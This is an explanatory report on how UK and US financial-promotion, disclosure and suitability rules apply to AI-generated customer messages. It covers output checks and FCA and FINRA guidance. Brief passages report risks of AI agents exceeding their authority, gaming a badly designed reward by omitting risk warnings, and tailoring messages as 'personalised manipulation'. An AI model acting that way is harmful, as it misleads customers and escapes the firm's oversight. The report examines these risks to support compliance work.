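# Making AI-Written Customer Messages Comply with Financial Communication Rules

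## What the rules require of a message to a customer

Banks, brokers, insurers and investment advisers must follow rules that govern much of what their messages to customers may contain. Many of these firms now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, to draft the messages, and sometimes to send them without a person reading each one. The rules were designed for human authors, such as a marketing team that writes one brochure for thousands of readers, or an adviser who writes one letter to one client. But an LLM can write thousands of different letters.

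In the UK the main rule-maker is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its Handbook contains a Conduct of Business Sourcebook, COBS, which covers investments. In the US the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities markets, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers. Both countries regulate how a firm promotes a product, what it must disclose alongside certain claims, and whether a recommendation suits the person who receives it. An invented message from a bank to a customer with a savings account shows how these duties work:

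> Your savings are losing value. Move £10,000 into our Growth ISA, which returned 9% a year, before April.

An ISA (individual savings account) shelters savings or investments from UK tax. There is a deadline because the tax year ends on 5 April. We assume that the Growth ISA holds a single investment fund run by the bank.

### Promotion

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 21* (2000) prohibits a person acting in the course of business from communicating "an invitation or inducement" to engage in investment activity. UK regulators call such a communication a financial promotion. The invitation in the bank's message is "Move £10,000 into our Growth ISA". The word "our" ties it to the bank's business, and "before April" adds some pressure. "Your savings are losing value" would not be a promotion on its own, but here it gives the customer a reason to accept the invitation.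 According to the government's commentary on the Act (2000), section 21 reflects changing technologies and a blurred border between advertisements and unsolicited calls.

The prohibition does not apply to authorised firms, which have a regulator's permission to do business. An unauthorised firm can use a promotion that an authorised firm with the right permission has approved. The bank is authorised, so it may send its message, but if the message is a promotion, the FCA's content rules apply to it.

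The central rule is in the FCA's *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications*, which requires a firm to ensure that its promotions, and its other communications with customers about investment business, are fair, clear and not misleading. The standard is proportionate, so it varies with the medium, the purpose of the information and the kind of client. Under the accompanying guidance, a promotion for a product that puts the client's capital at risk should make that clear, and a firm should not use words such as "guaranteed", "protected" or "secure" unless the term is accurate and the firm explains prominently what it covers. The Growth ISA message contains none of those words, but it also doesn't indicate that the £10,000 could lose value, which a saver whose money is in a bank account may well not assume.

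COBS 4.2 is worded strictly, requiring a firm to "ensure" that its messages are fair, clear and not misleading. For banking and savings messages, the FCA's *BCOBS 2.2 The fair, clear and not misleading rule* requires only reasonable steps towards the same standard. A firm that took reasonable steps but still sent a misleading message has breached COBS 4.2, but the customer cannot sue for damages under section 138D of the Act for that breach. The quality of a firm's checking can therefore determine whether it owes customers compensation through the courts.

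The Consumer Duty sits above these rules and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including that they can understand what they are told. The FCA's *Targeted Clarifications of Handbook Materials Instrument 2026* amended this text in June 2026, mostly by replacing the phrase "Principle 12 and PRIN 2A" with the defined term "Consumer Duty". It did not change the chapters on promotion and suitability (COBS 4, 9 and 9A). The Duty's rules on consumer understanding cover more than the promotion rules do. They apply to sales-related and post-sale communications as well as advertisements, and to any firm that produces, approves or distributes these communications, even if it has no direct relationship with the customer. They would cover a generated reply to a question about exit charges, even though the reply promotes nothing.

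In the United States, FINRA's Rule 2210 classifies a written message by how many retail customers receive it within 30 days. A message to more than 25 is a retail communication, and a message to 25 or fewer is correspondence (FINRA, 2026, Regulatory Notice 26-14). The category determines how the firm must supervise the message, including whether a qualified person must approve it before use. Messages in both categories must be fair and balanced, and a firm may not make any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" claim. Investment advisers instead follow the SEC's Marketing Rule, which bars untrue statements of material fact and requires a reasonable basis for believing that the adviser could substantiate a material claim if the SEC demanded it. An advertisement that describes potential benefits must also give fair and balanced treatment to the material risks. A dollar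 version of the Growth ISA message would fail under either rule because it mentions a return and no risk.

### Disclosure

Disclosure rules mostly require a firm that mentions one thing to mention another as well. The FCA's *COBS 4.5A Communicating with clients (including past, simulated past and future performance)* sets them for business under MiFID, a regime for investment services that the UK inherited from the EU. A firm must name itself. If it refers to a potential benefit of an investment, it must also give a fair and prominent indication of the relevant risks, in type at least as large as the predominant size in the message. If it refers to a particular tax treatment, it must state prominently that the treatment depends on individual circumstances and may change. The term "tax-free" plainly counts as such a reference, but it is arguable whether the word "ISA" alone does.

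The claim "returned 9% a year" must meet a longer set of conditions, which the FCA's *COBS 4.6 Past, simulated past and future performance (non-MiFID provisions)* repeats for promotions outside MiFID business. The past return must not be the most prominent feature of the message, which is hard to achieve in only eighteen words. The firm must show performance for the preceding five years, or for the product's whole life if shorter, in complete 12-month periods. It must state the period and the source, and warn prominently that the figures are past performance and not a reliable guide to future returns. If the 9% is gross, the firm must disclose the effect of fees and charges. A further condition, on exchange rates, applies only to figures in a foreign currency. The bank's message gives no period, source or warning, and a reader cannot tell whether the 9% is before or after charges.

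The demand for 12-month periods has a point that a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose the fund's five annual returns were +30%, −15%, +28%, −6% and +16%. Multiplying the yearly growth factors gives

1.30 × 0.85 × 1.28 × 0.94 × 1.16 ≈ 1.542,

and the fifth root of 1.542 is about 1.09. "Returned 9% a year" is then a correct statement of the compound average, and it conceals two losing years out of five. The firm can get the number right and still break the rule.

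Forecasts must meet further conditions. A language model told to make the offer concrete might add that £10,000 growing at 9% would reach £15,386 after five years. The arithmetic is right, but the sentence is now an indication of future performance. Under COBS 4.5A the firm would need reasonable assumptions supported by objective data, scenarios for good and bad markets, and another prominent warning. Without the data, it should not give the forecast. In the US, Rule 2210 has long been stricter. It generally bans projections, with exceptions, though FINRA has filed a proposal with the SEC to bring its treatment of them closer to the rules for investment advisers. The Marketing Rule already lets advisers show past returns under conditions similar to the British ones. An adviser that advertises gross performance must show net performance with at least equal prominence and, except for private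 funds, must generally give figures for one, five and ten years.

Different rules cover loans. The FCA's *COBS 4 Communicating with clients, including financial promotions* excludes promotions of qualifying credit, which the FCA covers in its consumer credit sourcebook, CONC. CONC's requirements also depend on what the message says. A lender that quotes an interest rate or a cost figure generally has to add a representative example of what a borrower would pay. In the US, Regulation Z under the Truth in Lending Act works the same way. For instance, a lender that advertises the monthly payment on a fixed-term loan must also state the repayment terms and the annual percentage rate.

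### Suitability

A firm can send a promotion to anyone the rules allow it to address. A personal recommendation must be suitable for the particular person who receives it, so the firm has to know enough about that person to judge. The line between the two is part of the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not.

According to the FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*, a message is a personal recommendation if it meets four conditions. It is addressed to someone as an investor or potential investor (or as that investor's agent). It recommends a step involving a particular investment, such as buying, selling or holding it. It presents the step as suitable for that person, or bases it on a consideration of that person's circumstances. It is not issued exclusively to the public.

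On a billboard, the Growth ISA message would fail the last condition. In an email it meets the first two and the last, and the case turns on suitability and circumstances. Picking recipients by some factor, for instance everyone with more than £10,000 in cash, does not automatically make the email a personal recommendation. Telling the customer about the factor very likely does. The FCA puts the question as one of how the message would appear to a reasonable investor: would that investor think the firm had written because the product suits them, or because of their circumstances? "Your savings are losing value" already leans that way. A few more facts would settle it:

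> You have £14,200 in an account paying 1%, and you told us in May that you won't need it for ten years. Move £10,000 into our Growth ISA.

The firm has given the balance, the interest rate and the ten-year horizon as its reasons, and all three are circumstances of this customer. A less detailed message would also be enough to count as a recommendation. The FCA gives "people like you tend to buy this product" as an example of an implicit recommendation.

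The guidance also treats a recommendation as personal if the firm presents it as based on the customer's circumstances, even if the firm never used them. A model that writes "given your situation" as a pleasantry, with no customer data, can therefore cause the firm to make a personal recommendation. Adding "this is not advice" is unlikely to change that if the firm has also written that the product would suit the customer's needs. Firms often adopt language models for customer messages in order to personalise them, and personal detail is what turns a promotion into advice.

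Once a message is a personal recommendation, the suitability rules apply. The FCA's *COBS 9A.2 Assessing suitability* covers MiFID business and insurance-based investments. The firm must obtain the necessary information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance), and may recommend only what is suitable. Without that information, it must not make a recommendation. For the Growth ISA, the bank would need to know, where relevant, the customer's income, other assets and regular commitments, how long the money can stay invested, and whether the customer has ever held an investment that fell in price. The bank would be responsible for the assessment even if software carried it out. If the £10,000 were coming out of another fund, the bank would also have to show that the benefits of switching exceeded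 the costs. For other investment advice, the FCA's *COBS 9.2 Assessing suitability* requires firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that a recommendation is suitable, based on similar information.

That wording is in force in December 2026 but will soon change. In March, the FCA's *CP26/10* proposed merging COBS 9 and 9A and having advisers consider "sufficient" rather than "necessary" information. The final rules were published on 2 December in the FCA's *PS26/27* (2026) and take effect on 2 June 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*). They are meant to encourage limited scope advice, which the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* describes as a suitable recommendation based on a limited set of the client's circumstances, needs or objectives. The bank could then advise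 on this one decision without reviewing the customer's whole finances, though it would still need the relevant facts.

Firms with permission can also offer targeted support, which the law firm HSF Kramer calls a halfway house between guidance and advice. They sort consumers into groups with shared needs or objectives and send each group a ready-made suggestion. The FCA Handbook glossary excludes most targeted support from its definition of *personal recommendation*. Nineteen firms had permission to offer targeted support by early December 2026, according to Wraight. The same words about a Growth ISA could therefore count as a promotion from one bank, targeted support from another and unsuitable advice from a third.

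The equivalent US rule for broker-dealers is the SEC's Regulation Best Interest. A broker that recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest and not put its own interest first. Among other things, it must understand the product's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation serves the customer, given their investment profile. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has a bright-line definition of "recommendation". They consider whether a message amounts to a call to action and would reasonably influence the investor to trade. The more closely a firm tailors the message to a person or group, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. "Move $10,000 into our growth fund" is a call to action even without the personal details, so an American broker may have to consider suitability sooner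 than a British bank would.

### What a check needs to know

An output check is any automated test that a firm runs on a generated message before the customer sees it. Rules differ considerably in what information the check needs, and grouping them by that information puts rules from different legal categories together.

Required wording is the easiest to test. A retail promotion for a fund in inherently illiquid assets has to include a set warning that it "invests in assets that may at times be hard to sell", and a few lines of ordinary code can check for that sentence. For the past-performance warning, the rule sets the meaning but lets the firm choose the wording, so the test must recognise paraphrases. It must also detect when the warning is required, which means recognising a claim like "returned 9% a year" as past performance however a model phrases it. A test that receives only the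 text cannot assess type size or prominence, which depend on the finished page or screen.

Checking factual accuracy requires an outside record. The fund's price history and charges will show whether the 9% is correct. "Your savings are losing value" is harder to check, because the balance of an account that pays any interest goes up. The claim is true only after adjusting for inflation, and only if the account's interest rate is below the inflation rate, so its accuracy depends on which customer receives it.

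To check overall balance, a person or model has to read the whole message and judge whether it would give the average person in the audience a fair impression, taking into account what the firm left out. This can't be checked against a database. Competent reviewers will sometimes disagree, and the proportionality in the UK standard makes some disagreement inevitable.

Whether a message suits a customer depends on facts that the message may not contain. The second version of the Growth ISA text gives the customer's cash balance and time horizon, but not their debts or ability to bear a loss. Even a checker with the full customer file may miss a problem if it reviews messages one at a time. The FCA notes that a series of transactions, each suitable in isolation, can be unsuitable if the firm recommends them too often.

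The check must first identify which rules apply, and the message text alone may not be enough to do so. FINRA distinguishes retail communications from correspondence by the number of recipients within 30 days, and the UK definition of a personal recommendation treats an open web page differently from an email.

### How to score a check

Most output checks beyond simple word searches use a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, here "breach" or "compliant". A guard model is a classifier, usually a language model, that developers have trained to label a user's query or a model's response this way. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a firm prompts to assess another model's output against written criteria, without special training for the task.

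Researchers score all of these by comparing the check's labels with labels they take to be correct. Suppose a bank generates 1,000 messages, of which 50 break a rule:

| | Breaks a rule | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags the message | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Check passes the message | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of breaches that the check catches, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are breaches, which is 40 of 135, or about 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant messages that the check flags, which is 95 of 950, or 10%. The missed-breach rate is the share of released messages that break a rule. If the bank releases everything the check passes, this rate is 10 of 865, or about 1.2%.

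F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 here is about 0.43. F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so flagging everything would not produce a high score. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a poor guide when breaches are rare. This check is 89.5% accurate, but a check that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

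Precision also depends on how common breaches are. With the same recall and false-positive rate but only 5 breaches in 1,000 messages, the check would catch 4 and wrongly flag about 100, so precision would drop to roughly 4%. A precision or F1 score from a test set that is half breaches is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a bank's reviewers will face.

All of these figures depend on the labels that researchers treat as correct. There is rarely doubt about whether a warning is missing, but the label for overall balance is the opinion of whoever marked the test set. For balance, 80% recall means that the check flagged four-fifths of the messages that person considered breaches.

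## How the UK's Financial Conduct Authority treats automated messages

The FCA has no separate rules for AI-written messages and does not plan to make any. An AI-generated email about an ISA has to meet the same standards on promotion, disclosure and suitability as one that an employee wrote. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the FCA's AI publications since April 2024 and describes their legal force as "No new AI rules". These reviews, speeches, web pages and examples, most of them issued in the second half of 2026, cover how firms should apply existing rules.

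Those documents are good evidence of what the FCA expects but poor evidence of what firms achieve, because a description of careful testing does not show how many banks test carefully or how many misleading messages reach customers. Law firms' commentary should also be read with some care, because lawyers turn broad duties into specific tasks. For instance, WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises firms to test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm wherever AI influences customer communications. That is a sensible reading of the Consumer Duty, but the Duty contains no test procedure for language models.

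### Who is answerable

The FCA holds the firm responsible for a generated message, and it can also hold individuals in the firm responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms assign responsibility for their main activities to named senior managers, who need regulatory approval. The FCA can act against one of these managers if the firm broke a rule in an activity the manager was responsible for and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

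If a model sends the Growth ISA message, with no risk warning, to 40,000 savers, the bank has broken the promotion rules whatever the cause. Whether the manager in charge of retail savings is also held responsible depends on what she did beforehand. Her position would be weak if nobody had retested the system after the supplier changed the model, and stronger if her staff had tested it and could stop it after the first few bad emails. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* recommends that firms keep evidence of who owns each AI process, who approved it, what controls apply when it changes, and how staff monitor it and escalate problems such as drift, a gradual change in how a system performs.

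A firm that checks promotions with software must still ensure that they are fair, clear and not misleading, so the bank remains responsible for the Growth ISA message even if a guard model passes it. If the bank is approving a promotion for an unauthorised company, the law requires approval by an authorised firm, so a vendor's program cannot give it. Using a checking tool is some evidence that a firm has taken care, and the evidence is stronger if the firm knows the tool's recall on the firm's messages.

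### The call for practical guidance

Early in 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the financial regulators, concluded that firms needed more help and recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance would cover how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI systems they are accountable for. *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (Latham & Watkins, LawFuel, 2026) reports that firms welcomed the absence of AI-specific regulation but found it hard to work out how the existing framework applied to new and untested uses.

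COBS 4.2 requires that a bank's messages not mislead. A bank can check that a brochure complies by reading it. For a system that will write 40,000 different emails next month, the bank has to decide how many to read and what error rate is tolerable, and the rule was not written to address either question.

In June the FCA promised examples of good and poor practice. FOW (2026), a trade publication, reported a blog post in which Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, said the regulator was talking to firms about governance, model testing, customer outcomes and explainability. A review by Sheldon Mills came out first.

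### The Mills Review

The FCA's Board asked Mills to review how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and found the overall framework sound. The firms and other bodies that responded wanted clarity about the existing system rather than a different one. Mills's seven recommendations are advice to the FCA's Board and executives, who decide what to do with them, so the review does not bind firms.

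The "autonomy spectrum", which Mills defines by what the human does, is probably the most useful part for customer messages. The table applies his five roles to the Growth ISA campaign, using invented examples.

| Human role | Division of work in the Mills Review | Growth ISA example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | A marketer has a model shorten her draft |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | They plan the campaign and revise the text in turns |
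| Consultant | AI compares options and recommends; the human decides | The model ranks several versions and the marketer picks one |
| Approver | AI prepares actions that the human authorises | The model writes to each customer and an employee releases each email |
| Observer | AI acts within agreed limits; the human monitors outcomes | The model writes and sends; an employee watches error and complaint figures |

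In the first three rows, a person can read everything that goes out, provided the campaign uses one text. Volume begins to matter in the fourth row. Reading 40,000 emails at one minute each would take an employee about 667 hours, or nearly 18 working weeks. A bank in that position will be tempted either to approve emails without reading them or to move to the last row, where it sends most messages without anyone reading them first. Mills notes that accountability becomes harder to trace as systems move along the spectrum, especially where models change over time and firms depend on outside providers. No firm told him that the senior managers' regime should change, though many were considering how to keep complying with it as automation increases. He agrees that the regime still applies and leaves firms and regulators to work out how.

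Mills thinks that many firms could be much further along the spectrum by 2030, in functions including customer support and compliance, but doubts that full autonomy would fit well within the current framework. He also thinks that personalised selling based on detailed knowledge of a customer could help a firm match products to needs, but could equally support opaque pricing and "personalised manipulation". Checking messages one at a time could miss this manipulation. If a model learned to stress the tax deadline to anxious customers and the 9% return to confident ones, each email might pass on its own, and only a comparison across customers would reveal the pattern.

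In the review, Mills reports that only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. He sees AI as a way to reach some of the people who go without advice. But he warns that AI blurs the regulatory perimeter, because UK law regulates activities, and general-purpose tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight. His first recommendation is to "secure and adapt" the perimeter.

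### The October examples

On 19 October the FCA published its examples of good practice and areas for improvement. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from supervision, talks with industry and the AI Lab, a programme in which firms try out AI systems with the FCA's support. According to the Latham & Watkins article, they fall under three headings: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

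The examples under the first heading are the most relevant to messages. *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that they deal with testing results across customer groups. A bank therefore needs results for each group as well as an average. An output check might find that 95% of generated replies are clear and accurate, but that the figure is 97% for most customers and 77% for the tenth who mention a bereavement, a debt or an illness (0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95). The customers whom the Duty is most intended to protect would then get a wrong or confusing reply almost one time in four. To find this out, the bank has to label its test messages by type of customer, and many test sets lack these labels.

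The governance examples cover assigning responsibility, and the resilience examples cover preparing for disruption. The FCA also repeated that firms remain responsible for AI services that third parties supply, and it warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). For example, a bank may test its system in March and find few errors, then see the wording of its replies change in June because the supplier has updated the model. Unless the contract requires the supplier to give notice of updates, the bank may not know that its March results are out of date.

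EconoTimes noted that the examples introduce no new requirements, so they cannot set a minimum recall for an output check or a maximum missed-breach rate. They may still have some legal weight, because a firm that had ignored published examples of good testing would probably find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable steps if a customer sued over a misleading promotion.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the examples helped. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in a comment piece (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026) that they shed little light on the FCA's expectations. Latham & Watkins was more positive. Its article advised firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence, because the law firm expected closer supervision. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported a stronger warning from lawyers, who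 expected supervisory and enforcement action over failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 companies. That number concerns the use of AI in general, so it is not a count of firms that sent customers bad messages.

The FCA has been more specific about promotions outside its work on AI. In findings summarised by Financial Institutions News, the better firms tested promotions to confirm that customers understood them, kept the core message visible on mobile, email and social media, and recorded how teams agreed the wording. The weaker ones overemphasised benefits, did little or no consumer testing and monitored the results inadequately. Most of this also applies to generated text, but recording how teams agreed the wording is harder when a model writes a new version for every customer, because there is no fixed wording to agree. A firm could approve the instructions, the permitted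 claims and a sample of outputs, but it would then rely on its output checks for everything outside the sample.

In a speech on the day of the October publication, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that the regulator was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into current work. She also wanted major incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes. Reports of near misses would be valuable because customers can't complain about emails they never receive. If a check stops 5,000 emails with a false interest rate, nobody outside the firm learns how often models make that mistake unless the firm reports it.

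### Agents that write and act

The FCA's next publication, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), dated 24 November, covers AI systems that take actions, such as moving money, as well as producing text. It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) describes it in detail in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*.

The regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether they built the system or bought it. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls would manage them in real time and under stress. A monthly review of sampled chats might be enough to estimate the error rate, but it is not a real-time control. If the system can open the Growth ISA as well as recommend it, the customer's money will have moved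 before the review takes place. The FCA also said that firms must communicate transparently, according to *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (O’Hanlon, 2026).

Customers will have agents too, and Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Agents complicate disclosure rules that assume a human reader. If a saver tells her agent to find a better return on her cash, the agent might read the bank's email, including the risk warning, and move £10,000. The bank's message would be compliant, but the saver might never see the warning. The Consumer Duty covers whether customers can understand what firms tell them, but a firm has little control over how a customer's agent summarises its email.

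The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, has asked the FCA for clear expectations on record keeping, escalation and disputes in which no human took part, such as an exchange between a customer's AI agent and a firm's chatbot. In the same submission to the Mills Review, summarised in A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI*, the Ombudsman also wanted firms to explain how AI had contributed to a decision. This suggests that firms should keep the exact text of each generated message, the customer data and instructions given to the model, and the model version. With only the text, a firm facing a complaint two years later could show what it had told the customer but might struggle to explain why.

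### Targeted support

Targeted support, which falls between guidance and advice, began in April 2026 and covers pensions and retail investments. It lets an automated service make suggestions more freely, because the firm does not have to assess each person as an adviser would.

The bank with the Growth ISA would first define a group, such as customers who hold more than a year's spending in cash, have no expensive debts and do not expect to need the money for at least five years. It would then write a suggestion for that group, such as moving part of the cash into a diversified fund within an ISA. The bank would need good grounds to expect that following the suggestion would leave people in the group better off. After that, software would sort customers into the group and send them the suggestion, explaining that it was designed for people in similar circumstances and was not individual advice.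 The message would still need its risk warning because the general content rules continue to apply.

This arrangement suits automation because people make the difficult judgement once, before any message goes out. An output check then has to confirm from the bank's records that the customer belongs to the group, and confirm that the message gives the group's suggestion unaltered. Both are easier than judging from a full customer file whether investing £10,000 in a fund suits a particular person.

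A language model can undo this advantage by tailoring its help to the customer. For example, a customer might reply, "I might lose my job in the spring. Should I still do it?" If the model answers that £4,000 would be more sensible in her case, it has replaced the group's suggestion with one based on her circumstances. That looks like a personal recommendation, so the suitability rules would apply. A safer design would treat the reply as a sign that she may no longer belong in the group, and withdraw the suggestion or pass her to an adviser. The bank would need to test whole conversations to check for this, since the opening message would pass either way.

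### AI Live Testing

The FCA has also helped some firms test AI systems on real customers through a scheme called AI Live Testing. Applications for the first cohort ran from 9 July to 15 September 2025, and the FCA planned to start work with the chosen firms that October. It intended to run two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each. Several of the uses involve messages to customers. PwC's *Scaling customer facing AI*, citing an FCA update from December 2025, lists complaints handling, help with spending and saving decisions, support for financial advice, and debt resolution.

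The FCA committed to publishing an evaluation report at the end of a process of about 12 months. Its 2026 priorities report for consumer investments repeated the commitment, according to FinTech Global's *FCA targets AI governance and off-channel messaging*. The October examples draw partly on the tests, so other firms already have access to some of the lessons.

Live tests, unlike guidance, could provide evidence of how systems behave with customers who are confused, upset or trying to get an answer that the firm should not give. But the participants are few, and because they volunteered and knew that the regulator was watching, they probably test more thoroughly than the average firm. Even a full set of error rates from ten or twenty of them would be better evidence of what firms can achieve than of what they typically achieve.

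### The dispute over general-purpose chatbots

A bank that puts a language model in its app is responsible for the model's replies. Responsibility is less clear when a saver asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini instead. EconoTimes reported in October that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. On this view, a saver who asks a general-purpose chatbot is not receiving regulated advice and has no formal route to compensation if the answer is bad.

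One can argue from the FCA's own guidance that chatbots are already breaching the perimeter. Suppose the saver types in her balance of £14,200, her 1% interest rate and her ten-year horizon, and the chatbot replies that a particular named fund would suit her. The reply recommends a step involving a particular investment, is based on her circumstances, and goes to her alone, so it appears to meet the four conditions for a personal recommendation at least as clearly as the bank's email did. None of those conditions depends on what else the tool can do. If, as Mills observes, the law regulates activities, it is odd for the answer to depend on what the developer built the tool to do.

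The four conditions define a personal recommendation, but a company needs authorisation only if it carries on a regulated activity by way of business. A chatbot provider can reasonably argue that its business is supplying a general tool, that it has no stake in the fund, and that the user chose the subject. This argument is weaker if the provider advertises the chatbot for money questions or connects it to the user's bank account. Requiring authorisation for every such answer would also have a practical drawback, because many providers would block the questions and most people do not use an adviser who could answer them instead.

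The FCA's November expectations moved partway towards the critics. According to Albu, the FCA said that a business may need authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider, and it listed financial promotions and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. It acknowledged that the questions are complex, especially where language models rely on personalised context, and said that it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. It added that Parliament sets the regulatory boundary. The October and November statements are compatible if the first describes ordinary chatbots in general and the second concerns what a particular product does. Even then, a provider can't be sure when adding memory, account data or personal detail would bring its product inside the regulatory boundary.

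In the meantime, many users misunderstand what protection they have. About 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, according to Mills. In an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers in April, only 40% correctly said that they would have no formal route for recourse if such a tool advised them on investment options. A smaller FCA survey in July covered 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. Both surveys, reported by EconoTimes, measured people's beliefs, not the quality of the chatbots' answers or whether anyone lost money.

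Rusu asked the providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline. A disclaimer could correct the mistake about recourse if people read it. It would do little to settle the legal argument, because it is unlikely to change whether something is a personal recommendation. That argument may not be settled until the review of the perimeter, which A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected within three to six months of July, so by early January 2027.

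## How US regulators treat automated messages

FINRA and the SEC, like the FCA, apply their existing rules to AI-written messages and hold the firm responsible for what it sends. But FINRA also requires a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, to approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. A language model writes much faster than a principal can read, and in July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop this requirement for many messages.

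### The firm's responsibility

FINRA set out its basic position in Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024). FINRA intends its rules to be technology-neutral, so the content standards apply equally to text from a person and text from a model. The notice added no requirements, but it made clear that the rules cover AI a firm buys as well as AI it builds, including features inside products it already uses. If a broker's email software gains a button that rewrites drafts, the broker is responsible for the rewritten emails and should evaluate the feature before staff use it.

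Some firms also use AI to review messages. FINRA expects these firms' policies to address the model's reliability and accuracy, the privacy and integrity of its data, and how the firm manages the risk of relying on a faulty model.

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, goes into more detail about testing and monitoring. It suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, and regularly check for errors and for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It also warns about AI agents that exceed their authority or pursue a badly designed reward at the investor's expense. For example, an agent rewarded for every deposit it brings in might learn to leave out the risks. FINRA presents most of this as things that firms "may want to consider", and sets no minimum accuracy. According to the chapter, firms have concentrated on internal work, and their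 most common use of generative AI is summarising documents and extracting information from them. FINRA and the firms therefore probably have less experience with AI-written customer messages.

### Correspondence or retail communication

Under FINRA's Q&A guidance on chatbots, a chatbot's message may be correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication (sent only to institutional investors). Suppose a customer asks a broker's chatbot about the growth fund, and it replies that the fund "returned 9% a year and suits long-term savers". If 25 or fewer retail customers receive that answer within 30 days, it is correspondence, and the firm can set its own review procedures, such as reading a sample afterwards. If a 26th receives it within those 30 days, it is a retail communication. Because it promotes a product, a principal should have approved it before its first use, even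 though the firm could not have known then how many customers would ask.

Wording also affects whether a message needs approval before use. Retail communications that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services are exempt. "The fund charges 0.6% a year" is probably exempt, but probably not if the model adds "which makes it a cheap way to invest".

Language models also rarely produce exactly the same text twice, and the definition counts the recipients of "a written communication". On a literal reading, 40,000 individually worded emails would be 40,000 pieces of correspondence with one recipient each, while one fixed email to the same people would be a retail communication. The firm would then need a principal's approval for the fixed email but not for the varied ones, which are harder to control. FINRA could reasonably answer that changing a few words does not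 create a new communication. A cautious firm would therefore group messages by content, but it would have to decide how much two messages must differ to belong in separate groups.

### The proposal in Notice 26-14

FINRA acknowledged these difficulties in Regulatory Notice 26-14, *Communications with the Public* (2026). It noted that the right supervisory standard for AI-generated text depends on the text's content and how it is distributed, and that the speed and volume of the messages make the problem worse. Brokers had already been asking for change for broader reasons. In letters reported in ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025), Robinhood, which runs a trading app, complained of "an unequal playing field" with investment advisers, and the Financial Services Institute, a trade association, asked for a more principles-based approach.

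Under the proposal, each firm would write procedures that determine which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to suit the firm's business, size and structure, and be reasonably designed to ensure that messages meet the content standards. A firm that let some messages go out unreviewed would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up. It would also have to keep evidence that it had followed the procedures and give it to FINRA on request. Firms could still choose to have a principal approve all retail communications.

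FINRA based this on its existing standard for institutional communications and added eight factors that firms should consider for retail ones:

1. the nature and complexity of the product or service, and how familiar the firm or its staff are with it;
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message, including people paid to contribute to it or who endorse it;
3. whether the message makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services;
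4. whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party;
5. whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or individual;
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons;
7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any history of problems that the firm's own reviews or its regulators have found with particular products, services or methods.

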